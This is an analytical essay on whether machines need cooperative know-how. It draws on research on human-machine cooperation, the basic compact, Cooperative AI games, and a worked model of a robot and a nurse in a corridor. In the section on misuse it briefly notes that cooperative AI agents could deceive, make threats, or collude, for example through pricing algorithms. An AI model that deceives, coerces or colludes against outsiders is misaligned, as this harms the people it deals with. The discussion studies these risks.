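# Cooperative Know-How in Machines: Whether Usefulness and Safety Require It

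## The question and the meaning of know-how-to-cooperate

Human–machine cooperation is a field of research, shared between psychology and engineering, on tasks that a person and an automated system carry out together, such as steering a car or keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) traces the use of the word "cooperation" for such pairs to papers published in 1983. Researchers in the field look for two abilities in each agent, human or machine. Know-how is the ability to do one's own part of the task alone. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to detect and manage interference with others and to make their work easier. Researchers agree that a machine needs know-how but disagree about whether it also needs know-how-to-cooperate. Some hold that a useful machine must itself know how to cooperate. Others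 hold that people can share work with a machine that lacks this ability, as long as they or its designers do the cooperating.

An example from Flemisch and colleagues makes the disagreement easier to see. A person carries a small table, trying not to drop it. When a second person takes the other end, the two share both the weight and the steering, since each affects where the table goes and whether it hits anything. If a small wagon replaces the second person, it bears the load, and one might say that it assists, but nobody would say that it controls the movement. If the wagon becomes a robot that senses its surroundings and tries to keep the table from bumping into obstacles, Flemisch and colleagues begin to speak of human and machine sharing control.

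At which step must the helper know how to cooperate? The second person uses this ability, often without seeming to, when she slows to match her partner or waits while he shifts his grip. The wagon doesn't need it because it has no plan of its own, so the carrier pulls it and watches for corners. The robot is the hard case. If a chair stands in the way, the robot may swing left around it when the person has already set off to the right. Each move is competent, but the table will end up on the chair unless one of them gives way. Being able to sense chairs doesn't mean the robot can notice that its partner has chosen the other side. The person can give way every time, but is that good enough?

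Flemisch and colleagues allow for a robot of this sort. They write that there can be shared control "without (enough) cooperation" when one of the agents falls below some threshold on a list of attributes. The list includes compatible goals, a way of settling conflicts, the ability to pass control back and forth, and actions and intentions that the other agent can trace and predict. They also describe cooperation without shared control, as when an onlooker calls out "you first" or "let me first open the door" and so cooperates with the carriers without touching the table. But they treat cooperativeness as a cluster of attributes, on the model of Wittgenstein's remarks about the word "game", and they do not say where the threshold lies. That probably matches how people use the word, but it is less helpful for deciding which of these attributes a machine can do without.

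Other sources use the term even more loosely. *Interacting with Machines*, a philosophical paper on whether an artificial agent can be a partner, notes that people often describe working with smart machines as a sort of cooperation, where they might once have spoken of using a tool. The National Academies asked participants in a workshop on intelligent human-machine collaboration to define the term beforehand. Some described humans and machines combining their strengths and compensating for each other's weaknesses, a definition the wagon nearly meets. Others wanted both sides to adapt their behaviour, intentions and communications to each other, which even the obstacle-sensing robot does not do.

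### Interference, and who manages it

The cognitive psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc proposed a tighter definition in 1996. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, restates it as two minimum conditions for a cooperative situation. First, each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other over goals, resources or procedures. Second, each agent tries to manage that interference to ease the other's activity or the common task, if there is one. Hoc does not require a common task, so two cooks making different dishes with a single oven are in a cooperative situation if each tries to keep out of the other's way.

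*Cooperation between drivers and automation* (Hoc, Young and Blosseville, 2009) treats a driver and a car's automatic system as separate agents with their own goals. The system's goal need be no more than a state of the car that it works to maintain. The paper uses "interference" for any effect of one agent's activity on another's goals, resources or procedures, including helpful effects. Positive interference includes mutual control, in which two agents check each other's work and point out errors. Conflict between agents is negative interference.

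A test-track experiment shows the negative kind. In *Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety*, Hoc, Mars and colleagues (2006) fitted a car with a device that steered to keep it in the centre of the lane, while the driver controlled the speed. The device and the drivers took bends differently, so they got in each other's way even though each could take a bend alone. The drivers also had trouble taking back the steering once the car left the conditions the device could handle. The researchers suspected complacency, though they cautioned that drivers would have needed longer experience with the device to reach higher trust and performance.

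By Hoc's definition, the wagon cannot be one of two agents in a cooperative situation because it pursues no goals. The carrier is simply using it. The robot meets the condition about goals, but whether it also manages interference depends on what its designers put in. Hoc's definition is symmetric, in that it requires *each* agent to manage the interference, but he wrote that this symmetry "can be only partly satisfied".

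Read literally, the definition excludes a machine that leaves all the managing to the person. The two are then agents in each other's way, even if the person always steps aside. Hoc's remark that the definition can be met partly admits a machine that does less than its share, but Hoc set no minimum. Much of the argument over cooperative machines concerns the difference between these two readings. One side can say that a machine that contributes nothing is not cooperating, and the other can reply that the work gets done anyway and that what to call it is secondary.

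### Know-how, know-how-to-cooperate and organisation

In *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, Millot and Lemoine (1998) turned Hoc's conditions, which describe a situation, into a specification for what an engineer should build. Drawing on earlier work in air traffic control, they set three conditions for a decision support system that cooperates with its user: the system must have enough know-how to solve problems on its own, it must have know-how-to-cooperate, and the people and the machine must be suitably organised.

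They then divided know-how-to-cooperate into managing interference and facilitating the goals of others. A decade later, *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems* (Millot and Vanderhaegen, 2008) explained the difference in terms of character: managing interference takes an ability to coordinate, and facilitating another's goals takes generosity. An agent can have some of one and none of the other. A table-carrying robot that stops whenever its partner changes direction manages interference in a limited way, but it doesn't make the carrying easier. To do that, it would have to lower its end on the stairs or wait at the door while the person finds the handle.

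Rauffet, following later work in the same tradition, divides what an agent needs to behave like this into an internal and an external side. Internally, the agent builds a model of its partner and uses it to infer what the partner intends and expects. Externally, it observes changes in the partner's behaviour, or changes the partner has caused in the task, and tells the partner what it is doing. Both sides are demanding for a machine, and Millot and Lemoine already wrote that their specification had to allow for the technical limits of artificial agents. Researchers still use Millot and Lemoine's division between know-how and know-how-to-cooperate. *Cooperation: Adaptability of shared functions between Humans and Machines* applies it to search-and-rescue robots, which move well through dangerous places but still depend on human decisions when something unforeseen happens.

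Organisation may be the most important of Millot and Lemoine's conditions for anyone who doubts that machines need to cooperate. They describe two basic forms. In a vertical organisation, one agent, usually the person, is responsible for all the decisions and may ask the other for advice. In a horizontal organisation, both agents are at the same level and act on the process directly. They can ignore each other if their tasks are independent, but otherwise they have to manage the interference between their goals. Millot and Vanderhaegen observe that settling the organisation is one way to prevent or resolve conflicts over decisions. A designer who gives the person the last word, or divides the work into independent parts, has therefore done some of the cooperating in advance, so the machine needs less ability to cooperate.

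But when Millot and Lemoine evaluated both forms, they found that the choice of structure was not enough to bring about real cooperation between human and machine, so they went on to specify the abilities required. Those abilities need not all be in the machine. Millot and Vanderhaegen describe an air traffic control system whose know-how was the ability to detect every conflict between aircraft and solve those that involved only two. In one of its modes, the human controllers supplied the know-how-to-cooperate by deciding which conflicts to hand over to it. Millot and Vanderhaegen also replace organisation, as the third condition, with a "need-to-cooperate", which depends on whether an agent's own know-how and spare capacity are adequate to the task, and whether it has the motivation and trust to work with another. An agent that can comfortably do everything alone has little reason to cooperate.

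How much know-how-to-cooperate a job requires also depends on why the agents are working together. Rauffet uses the researcher Kjeld Schmidt's distinction between three forms of cooperation, all of which can occur when two people move the table. In augmentative cooperation, they carry it together because it is too heavy for one. In debative cooperation, they compare views on whether it will go through the door sideways. In integrative cooperation, one carries it while the other, who has the keys, goes ahead to unlock the door. A machine can carry half of a load with very little ability to cooperate, but it would probably need more to take part in a debate.

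### Cooperation in action, in planning and about cooperation itself

Hoc sorted the activities of cooperating agents into three levels, which differ mainly in how far they stand from the immediate task.

Cooperation in action means detecting, anticipating and resolving interference in real time, over the short term. In a second experiment by Hoc, Mars and colleagues, for example, the driver steered and a device gave an alert whenever the car strayed more than 60 centimetres from the centre of the lane. In one version the driver heard a noise on the side of the deviation. In another the steering wheel moved to prompt a turn the other way. The researchers noted no adverse effects on cooperation, in contrast to their trial of the device that did the steering itself. They called these arrangements mutual control, although in the alert itself the device checks the driver and the driver does not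 check the device.

Cooperation in planning builds and maintains a common frame of reference, which is the agents' shared internal understanding of the situation and of each other's plans. It covers the objective, the plan and who does what. In Flemisch and colleagues' story, two people are carrying a table to a bus. They may have talked beforehand about why and how to move it, so neither is surprised when the other turns towards the street. An external aid can support this shared understanding but is separate from it. One example is a common work space, a display where people and the machine post problems, plans and solutions.

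Meta-cooperation is the level furthest from the task. Agents develop a common code for communicating and models of themselves and their partners, and Rauffet notes that this depends on longer experience of working together. Flemisch and colleagues describe a person who has come to trust a machine with routine operations and assigns them to it without checking or negotiating. For larger decisions, the same person still relies on rules about who should do what. The machine in this example is still learning how to cooperate and cannot yet decide how to divide the work.

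The levels let us ask how much know-how-to-cooperate a machine has, not only whether it has any. An alert that depends on a distance of 60 centimetres works at the level of action. It needs no plan for the journey or model of the driver. If such an alert is enough for the job, a machine can do without the abilities of planning and meta-cooperation, at least where the driver has them.

### Three questions that need separate answers

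People often conflate three questions when they make claims about cooperative machines: whether a machine can help people cooperate with each other, whether people can cooperate with a machine that does not cooperate back, and whether the resulting joint performance is safe.

A machine can help people cooperate with each other without being anybody's partner, as a shared calendar does. In *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, Palanque points out that research on human-machine teams has mainly considered one operator with one automated system, while a separate field, computer-supported cooperative work, has for decades studied how groups of users reach objectives that no individual could. Rauffet's work falls partly between the two. He considers automated systems that act as a teammate within a team and others that act as a coach above it, and he applied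 a method for monitoring common ground to the dialogue between two fighter pilots, as a step towards a system that could coach them. Evidence that a machine improves coordination among people is useful, but it does not show whether one person can work alongside that machine when the two have different goals.

People can cooperate with a machine that does not cooperate back in the everyday sense, but not on a strict reading of Hoc's definition, because only one agent is managing the interference. A more useful question is how much work this leaves to the person. Somebody has to foresee what the machine will do and work around it, and the less the machine contributes, the more of this the person has to do. The amount of work depends partly on whether people can see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do and change what it does (observability, predictability and directability). A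 designer can provide much of this without giving the machine a model of its partner.

Safety is a separate question, because a team can get on well and still be dangerous. Rauffet, adapting earlier work, describes four ways in which a human-machine team fails. In a "blind" team, the machine shares too little information. In a "rogue" team, the work is badly divided and the machine intrudes, which overloads the person. In an "incompetent" team, the person trusts the machine too much and stops catching its mistakes. In a "pseudo" team, the person trusts it so little that checking its work uses up the time. Blind and rogue teams fail because the machine cooperates badly. Incompetent and pseudo teams fail at least partly because of how much the person trusts the machine, so a machine with excellent know-how-to-cooperate could still end up in either.

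Usefulness and safety may therefore need different amounts of cooperative ability. For example, Rauffet says that the blind team's decisions get worse quickly when the situation changes and it fails to notice something new, which suggests that it may do well until then. A user who judges the machine by ordinary days will rightly call it useful. Flemisch and colleagues report a similar pattern in driving, where people find it hard to supervise automation for long periods and need time to take over again. They spend most of that time working out what is happening on the road, and only a little moving their hands and feet. Flemisch and colleagues argue that a driver who keeps sharing control with the machine can largely avoid the delay. If so, the extra cooperation matters most in the few seconds when something goes wrong.

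Conversely, a factory robot behind a fence can be quite safe with no know-how-to-cooperate, because the fence keeps its activity separate from the workers'. The robot begins to need some, or the workers begin to need more, only when the factory takes the fence down so that the robot can hand them parts.

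## Arguments from the nature of cooperation

The argument that machines need no know-how-to-cooperate extends the case of the fenced factory robot to machines that work among people. Its supporters do not write it out in steps, but a reconstruction would run as follows:

1. When agents share work and can interfere with each other, someone has to detect the interference and resolve it.
2. The people who use the machine can do this while they work.
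3. The people who design the machine can do it in advance.
4. Therefore the machine does not need to do it.

The first step follows Hoc's definition, except that Hoc required each agent to manage interference, while the argument requires only that someone does. The second and third steps are more doubtful. Users and designers will manage some interference, but the conclusion follows for a particular job only if together they can manage all the interference that matters in that job, so the argument could hold for a lift but not for an autopilot.

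The third step is also ambiguous. A designer can remove interference, as the fence does, or write a rule that lets the machine deal with interference when it arises, such as one that stops the robot whenever a worker steps into its path. A machine with that rule has a little know-how-to-cooperate, no matter who wrote it. If we credit the designer in both cases, the argument becomes true of almost any machine and no longer helps anyone decide what to build. The argument is worth testing only if it means that designers remove the interference and give the machine no ability to manage it.

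Even then, the argument covers only interference. Know-how-to-cooperate also includes making other agents' work easier, which a supporter of the argument would have to treat as welcome but optional.

### The machine as medium and as tool

One can defend the second step by treating the machine as something that people cooperate through. In *CSCW*, an early paper on what computer-supported cooperative work should study, Bannon and Schmidt (1989) define cooperative work as multiple persons working together to produce a product or service. The workers at a steel rolling mill cooperate in this sense when they watch and adjust the machinery. They may not think of themselves as a group, and they often communicate only through what each does to the mill. People also cooperate through shared records, sometimes without knowing who else uses them. The mill and the records are a medium, and only the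 people have know-how-to-cooperate.

This supports the second step of the argument, but Bannon and Schmidt undermine the third. Cooperating people put effort into fitting their tasks together. When the tasks are uncertain, they cannot plan this in advance, so they renegotiate it more or less continuously. Bannon and Schmidt point out that when office staff work to rule, doing only what the written procedures require, the office soon stops functioning. Designers of early office software had built those procedures into their systems, which by 1989 had a reputation as failures.

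A better system leaves people room to sort things out themselves. One example in the paper is GROVE, a 1988 program that let several authors work on one outline while they talked over a voice link. The software did not have to follow the conversation. XCP, an experimental project-management tool, tracked and prompted people according to a formal plan. Its designers described it as working "in partnership with its users", but Bannon and Schmidt thought the approach unrealistic for a wide range of offices.

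The medium position works best when there is a person at the other end. A device that steers a car towards the centre of its lane has its own goal, in Hoc's sense, and there is no colleague behind it for the driver to negotiate with.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people should treat machines that act by themselves as powerful tools. In 1997, he recommended rapid, reversible operations with immediately visible effects, because they lead to interfaces that are "comprehensible, predictable and controllable" (quoted in the blog post *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents*). In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that a good design can offer high levels of both human control and automation, although designers had usually assumed that more of one meant less of the other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI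 collaboration, illustrates his idea with the digital camera, which measures light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer keeps control of the picture.

Much of the cooperation in such a design happens before anyone uses the tool. The Next Web (2022) lists some of Shneiderman's guidelines for designers, including previews of expected actions, audit trails, and reviews of failures and near misses. But the camera is an easy case, because a photographer who sees a bad exposure can take another picture. Visible effects and reversible operations allow a user to manage interference alone, and a pilot whose aircraft has descended too low may have neither.

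Shneiderman also objects to the word "teammate". According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he believes it encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what is distinctive about computers. His critics reply that he wrongly assumes a teammate must be like a human, when a machine can work with people on interdependent problems without imitating them. If they are right, the case against imitating humans does not settle how much cooperative ability a machine should have.

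### Joint activity and the basic compact

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues set out the opposing case at length in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), building on the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation. They count an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and each party's actions depend on the others'. By this definition, two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have worked in parallel rather than jointly.

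The parties to a joint activity enter into what Klein and colleagues call a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordination. Each party agrees to relax some of its short-term goals, stay reasonably predictable, look out for misunderstandings and repair them, and tell the others before dropping out. In one example, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she slows down and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. If Bob isn't sure that she has agreed, he may think she is lost when she takes a string of side streets, and give up. Alice may then drive around looking for him.

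The compact relies on common ground, which is close to the common frame of reference in Hoc's account. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process in which people keep testing and repairing what they think they share. They describe a senior anaesthetist who returned to an operation, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The resident corrected his colleague's picture of the case by answering that this was better than "nice and bradycardic". He meant that the heart had slowed and that his treatment for this had overshot.

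Klein and colleagues argue that to take part in joint activity, a machine needs to understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal when it can't continue, understand its teammates' signals, and negotiate goals when the situation changes. They concede that no automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could do all this. They thought a future machine might, at best, belong to a team in the way a young child can.

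Klein and colleagues illustrate the shortfall with a web service for driving directions. It offers the fastest route or the shortest, but a traveller may want the least confusing one, which depends on the landmarks she would recognise. The services of 2004 could not ask her about landmarks, as conversational software now could, and the paper said that people would have to compensate by using their own understanding of the machine's shortcomings. In practice, then, Klein and colleagues accept much of the second step, but they consider this compensation a burden and doubt that people can always manage it.

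### Observability, predictability and directability

A machine may be unable to enter into a full basic compact, but people can work with it much more easily if it is observable, predictable and directable. Klein and colleagues say these three properties support coordination, and they credit observability and directability to earlier researchers. They cite a 1989 report that the most automated flight decks often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. A pilot who can't answer those questions will struggle to know when to step in.

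People can make a software agent more predictable and directable even when it has no know-how-to-cooperate. Klein and colleagues describe doing this with policies, which are limits that people place on the agent from outside. People can change a policy while the agent is running, without touching its code, and a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. Policies are therefore a good example for the view that usefulness and safety do not require such know-how.

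Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, turn these properties into a method for designers. They first criticise a popular scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 while studying underwater robots. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. Johnson and colleagues argue that these levels indicate how independent a machine is, whereas designers need to know how the people and the machine depend on each other. The word "autonomy" also has two meanings. A machine may be able to do a whole task without help (self-sufficiency) but have no freedom to decide when or whether to act (self-directedness).

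Johnson and colleagues also distinguish hard interdependence from soft. Interdependence is hard when, for example, a computer cannot start an action until a human approves it. Soft interdependence covers help that a party could do without, such as a colleague's "watch your step" or "I'm running late". They suggest, from their own observations, that good teams differ from great ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

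To apply the method, a designer lists what each party needs from the other at each step. Suppose a computer finds options, selects one when the human asks, and carries it out when the human approves. The human needs to see the options, the reasoning behind the selection and the computer's confidence in it. The computer needs the human's preferences and any constraints on the action. Johnson and colleagues point out that if the designer now lets the computer select an option without waiting for a request, the human loses some control over the selection and can no longer see the alternatives, even though the machine seems to have moved up a level. This makes the machine less directable and less transparent (their word for roughly what others call observable).

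A designer does all this analysis in advance, so it partly supports the argument that Johnson and colleagues oppose. The properties they want also look much like the comprehensible, predictable and controllable interfaces that Shneiderman recommended in 1997. The tool and teammate camps could probably agree on many displays and controls. Soft interdependence is harder to agree on, because a useful remark depends on what the other party needs to hear at that moment. A designer can't write every such remark beforehand, and a machine that chose its own would need some know-how-to-cooperate.

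### Where users and designers may fail

Klein and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Sarter and Woods that tests the argument in a realistic case. A pilot prepares to land on one runway and programs the flight computer with several altitude limits for the descent. Air traffic control then moves the landing to the parallel runway. The limits still apply, but when the pilot enters the new runway the computer deletes them. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, only two responded in time to keep the aircraft within the limits. Four never noticed or understood what had happened, and the other 12 did so too late.

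Most of these pilots could recognise the interference, but not in time to recover before it did harm. When users are too slow, the second step fails and preventing the harm depends on the designer. Here the designer could have removed the interference by making the computer keep the limits until the pilot cancelled them. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on users, but weaker evidence that a flight computer has to be a team player. It is harder to say what a designer should do about a conflict that nobody has foreseen.

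The pilots also lacked information that was available in the machine. A plain message that the altitude limits were gone would probably have helped several of them, and a computer can display one without any model of the pilot, so observability may be enough here. But a machine with hundreds of things to report cannot usefully display them all. Klein and colleagues' ideal teammate would warn a pilot about the consequences he might not anticipate. Choosing those requires some idea of what he already expects, which goes beyond adding a display.

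Users learn to work around a machine by watching it, so what they have learned may go out of date if its behaviour changes in use. Its designers may not have foreseen the new behaviour. Giving the machine more know-how-to-cooperate can add to the problem, because adapting to a partner is itself a change in behaviour. Klein and colleagues admit that making agents more adaptable makes them less predictable, and that people may be reluctant to adapt to a machine that keeps adapting to them. A machine that changes therefore needs to signal its changes or stay within fixed limits. External policies can supply the limits, but somebody still has to know where to set them.

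I find the argument weakest when users have no attention to spare.

A display only helps someone who looks at it, and giving directions takes attention too. Interruptions can also do harm. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents, including some in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information while the pilots were going through a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps. A designer can reduce the number of messages in advance, but whether a particular message should wait depends on what the user is doing at that moment. A considerate colleague would check what the person is doing before speaking. To do the same, a machine must detect something about the person, which is know-how-to-cooperate on any interpretation of the term.

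Klein and colleagues report that two prominent automation researchers, Billings and Woods, doubted that machines could monitor a person's state and adjust to it well. A machine that judges a person's state badly may interrupt them more than one that doesn't try to judge it at all. So even if machines need cooperative ability, adding some may not help.

### Sharing a goal with a machine

Some philosophers would say that the pilots were never cooperating with the flight computer, because it did not share their goal. Michael Bratman developed an account of shared action for people. As *Interacting with Machines* summarises it, agents act together when they share a goal, intend to act towards it, and have common knowledge of each other's goals, intentions and actions. Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, give the example of two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint.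 Their actions fit together, but they aren't truly collaborating, because true collaboration requires both people to intend the result.

Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine intends an end. A machine may be very good at finding ways to reach a goal, but its designer or user supplies that goal, and the machine cannot evaluate or reconsider it. They associate the ability to evaluate goals with artificial general intelligence, which they did not expect soon. Their forecast may soon be outdated, but their point about where goals come from still applies to a flight computer or a lane-keeping device.

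Strasser and Wilby propose a weaker notion of joint action, under which a machine can be more than a tool. The person and the machine meet different minimum conditions: the person can choose and question the goal, and the machine contributes skill in reaching it. Young children seem to act jointly with adults before they have the rich set of connected beliefs that some philosophers require of an agent. Strasser and Wilby also reject the view that only a biological creature can qualify, since living things may be just one kind of agent.

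*Interacting with Machines* also allows for a weak sort of partnership but classifies the cases differently. It uses "coordination" for cases where people and machines pursue separate goals and take account of each other. When they have a common goal that a human has defined, it uses "collaboration" if humans have fully anticipated what the machine may do and "cooperation" if they have not. This use of "cooperation" is narrower than Hoc's, which requires no common goal. Social partnership, the fourth kind, requires conscious agents on both sides.

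That last condition is needed because Bratman's account has rivals. Some philosophers explain joint action by a special "we" form of intention, and others by mutual commitment or feelings between the parties. *Interacting with Machines* argues that these accounts presuppose conscious experience, and that roboticists favour Bratman's because they can model it as an exchange of information. A machine can process data about a shared goal and its partner's actions, but according to the paper, it cannot make a commitment in the full sense unless it has conscious experience.

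The dispute over shared goals has little bearing on whether the work gets done. Drivers on a motorway coordinate without any common goal beyond getting through safely, as Klein and colleagues observe, and Bannon and Schmidt call the notion of a shared goal "murky and dubious" even among human colleagues. The dispute matters more for what people should expect of a machine. *Interacting with Machines* distinguishes trust, which usually involves a belief in the other's good will, from reliance, which rests on how well a thing functions. A pilot can reasonably trust a human co-pilot to remember that the altitude limits still apply, but he can only rely on a flight computer to perform its actual functions, so he needs to know what they are.

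Whether a machine is simply a tool also matters for responsibility. If it is, we would normally look for fault in its user or designer. Strasser and Wilby suggest that a person deserves a smaller share of responsibility when the machine acts too fast for her to intervene or when she could not have predicted what it would do. These are the same conditions under which she cannot manage interference. Strasser and Wilby would assign some responsibility to the machine within a limited domain, but they admit that we have no idea how to punish one.

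### Four cooperative capabilities and their misuse

The argument so far has covered only encounters between machines and their users. A pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car is not a user and has not been trained to work around it. If the car has no driver either, only the designer is left to manage the interference. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) focus mainly on situations like this, where several parties have their own interests. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the intelligence of individual machines and should now give them the capabilities needed for cooperation, which they divide into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

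They use simple games to show why each is necessary. In the game for understanding, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. The payoffs to Row are:

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1 | −0.1 |
| Row chooses D | 0 | 1 |

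If Row thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*, then choosing C is worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) and choosing D is worth 1 − *p*. C is better only when *p* is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent. If Row understands Column's preferences, *p* is 1 and both do well, but if Row has no idea what Column wants, Row may choose D and both lose.

Players who understand a game may still fail to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone does badly, and hunting hare is safe. Each may know the payoffs and still choose hare for fear that the other will. Communication solves this, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting it. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, talk may achieve nothing, since both have a reason to claim that they will drive straight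 on. A driver who can make a credible commitment to go straight gives the other a reason to swerve. Institutions change the game. Two players who meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma each do best by defecting, but Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation can be stable if they play indefinitely and care enough about later rounds.

A self-driving car may need understanding to tell whether a pedestrian looking at her phone has noticed it, and communication to follow a police officer's wave. It may need commitment to assure another driver that it will not stay in his lane, so that he lets it cross. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that institutions such as congestion pricing could help whole populations of drivers. They also want tools that help people cooperate with each other, including translation and reputation systems, so their programme includes machines that act as a medium between people.

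Their case is weaker for a pilot and an autopilot. Dafoe and colleagues describe human-machine interaction as a "vertical" problem, in which the person's preferences take priority over the machine's. If designers succeed in giving the machine the preferences its user intends, the two have no conflict of interest, and problems of bargaining and credible promises largely disappear. They can still interfere with each other through ignorance or bad timing, as the pilots did, so understanding and communication still matter.

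The same capabilities can do harm. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can send convincing honest messages has also learned much of what it needs to deceive. An agent that can make credible commitments can also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices. They cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms may increase the risk of collusion even without explicit communication. If so, building agents that cannot communicate would not fully prevent collusion.

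Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative ability are beneficial on balance. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They add that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones in both biological and cultural evolution. The argument about coercion depends heavily on the gains being widely distributed. A customer who negotiates with a company's machine may have nothing comparable to offset the company's advantage. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that the balance depends on who gains the ability, and leave open when the harms would outweigh the benefits.

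They suggest favouring abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. An agent can ignore a channel for cheap talk if listening does not benefit it, so skill in using one may be fairly safe. Contracts that bind several parties may be safer than devices that let one party commit alone. Similarly, the designer of a simpler machine, such as a robot that needs to avoid collisions, might let it detect where people are going without giving it a detailed model of what they believe and want.

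### How much cooperativeness is enough

If a machine can have too little cooperative ability for one job and more than is wise for another, it would help to know where the minimum lies. Flemisch and colleagues suggest a threshold of cooperativeness but do not quantify it, and their list of attributes shows why doing so would be difficult. They describe one attribute, adaptivity, as a balance between flexibility and stability, so more flexibility could make a machine less cooperative if it upset that balance.

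A single score for all the attributes would also hide which ones matter in a given job. The flight computer in Sarter and Woods's study might have needed only a clearer message or a rule about altitude limits. A driverless car has to deal with people who have never agreed to cooperate with it. Even the robot carrying one end of a table might do well enough on a level floor by following its partner's pull, but need to warn its partner before the first stair.

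## Formal models of a person adapting to a machine

Whether the table-carrying robot should warn its partner before the stair depends partly on how likely the partner is to understand the warning. A formal model lets us calculate how likely that must be for the warning to be worthwhile. The simplest suitable model is a team problem, in which two agents share one payoff but each has information the other lacks. Neither has a reason to cheat, so they fail only because of what they don't know or can't work out. Computer scientists study the general form, in which agents act over many steps and see only part of the world, as the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.

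### A robot and a nurse in a corridor

In this constructed example, with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic, a delivery robot always keeps left in a hospital corridor. A nurse who knows this passes on the other side, and a smooth pass is worth 10 to the pair. In one meeting in ten, a trolley blocks the robot's side, which the robot detects but the nurse can't see. She can instead wait in a doorway until the robot has gone, which is always safe but slower, and is worth 6.

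The designers can choose between three robots that differ only in how they respond to the trolley. A rigid robot stops, which delays everyone and is worth 4. A second robot crosses to the nurse's side without warning and hits her, which is worth −100. A third signals before it crosses. If the nurse understands the signal, which happens with probability *r*, they pass smoothly. Otherwise they collide.

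| When the trolley blocks the robot's side | Value of that meeting | Average over all meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | 4 | 9.4 |
| Robot swings across without warning | −100 | −1 |
| Robot signals, then swings across | 110*r* − 100 | 11*r* − 1 |

The rigid robot averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The robot that swings across without warning behaves the same way as the rigid one in nine meetings out of ten, but it averages −1, so the nurse does better to wait every time. The signalling robot beats the rigid one only if 11*r* − 1 is more than 9.4, so *r* must exceed 104/110, or about 0.945. If the nurse understands nine signals in ten, the signalling robot averages 8.9. Passing it is still better than waiting, but she would do better with the rigid robot, which can't signal or swerve.

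For the general case, let *V* be the value of a smooth pass, *L* the size of the loss in a collision, and *D* the value of meeting a rigid robot when the trolley is in its way. Signalling is better when *rV* − (1 − *r*)*L* is greater than *D*, so the threshold is

*r* = (*L* + *D*) / (*L* + *V*).

The threshold depends on how bad it is to stop, but not on how often blockages occur, because the robots behave alike in every other meeting. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre and a stop is worth −20, the threshold falls to 80/110, or about 0.73. A more serious collision raises it. With *L* at 1,000 and *D* back at 4, the nurse would have to understand more than 99 signals in 100.

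All of this assumes that everyone in the corridor knows the robot keeps left. Suppose instead that one passer-by in ten is a visitor who doesn't know this and picks a side at random. Half of these visitors walk into the robot's path. They collide with it unless a trolley has already made it stop, so they average 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 4 = −89.6. The rigid robot's average over all passers-by drops to 0.95 × 9.4 + 0.05 × (−89.6) = 4.45. The hospital would then do better to make everybody wait, as it would whenever visitors make up more than about 7 per cent of the traffic.

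Partial cooperative ability can therefore be worse than none, but a rigid machine is a good choice only if the people around it are informed. The hospital could inform them by painting a line on the floor. Alternatively, the designers could make the robot stop for anyone in its path. If that always worked and a stop was also worth 4, the average would recover to 9.13. This is the same stopping rule the factory robot uses, and it needs no signal and no model of what the visitor is thinking.

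### What the person has to know

The nurse needs to know very little about the robot, not even where it is going or what it is carrying. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, define exactly the least an agent needs to know about its partner. They put two of the partner's possible strategies in the same group if exactly the same responses are best against both. To respond as well as possible, the agent needs to know only which group its partner's strategy belongs to. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not whether their cars are manual or automatic.

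Lauffer and colleagues computed these groups for small kitchens in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare food together. In one kitchen, the cooks had to fetch an onion and a tomato while walking round a central island without getting in each other's way. All the strategies fell into a single group. Neither cook needed to know anything in advance, including which way the other would go, because each could watch the other and respond.

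Being able to watch was essential. In another kitchen, the onion had to go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks could see each other, there were two groups, depending on who took which vegetable. When the pot blocked their view, there were six, because the cooks also had to know in advance when the tomato would go in. So watching a partner can replace prior knowledge, at least when there is time to react. The calculation for the island kitchen, however, covered only partners who themselves respond sensibly at every step, so it doesn't show that a cook could manage with a partner who walks straight ahead whatever happens.

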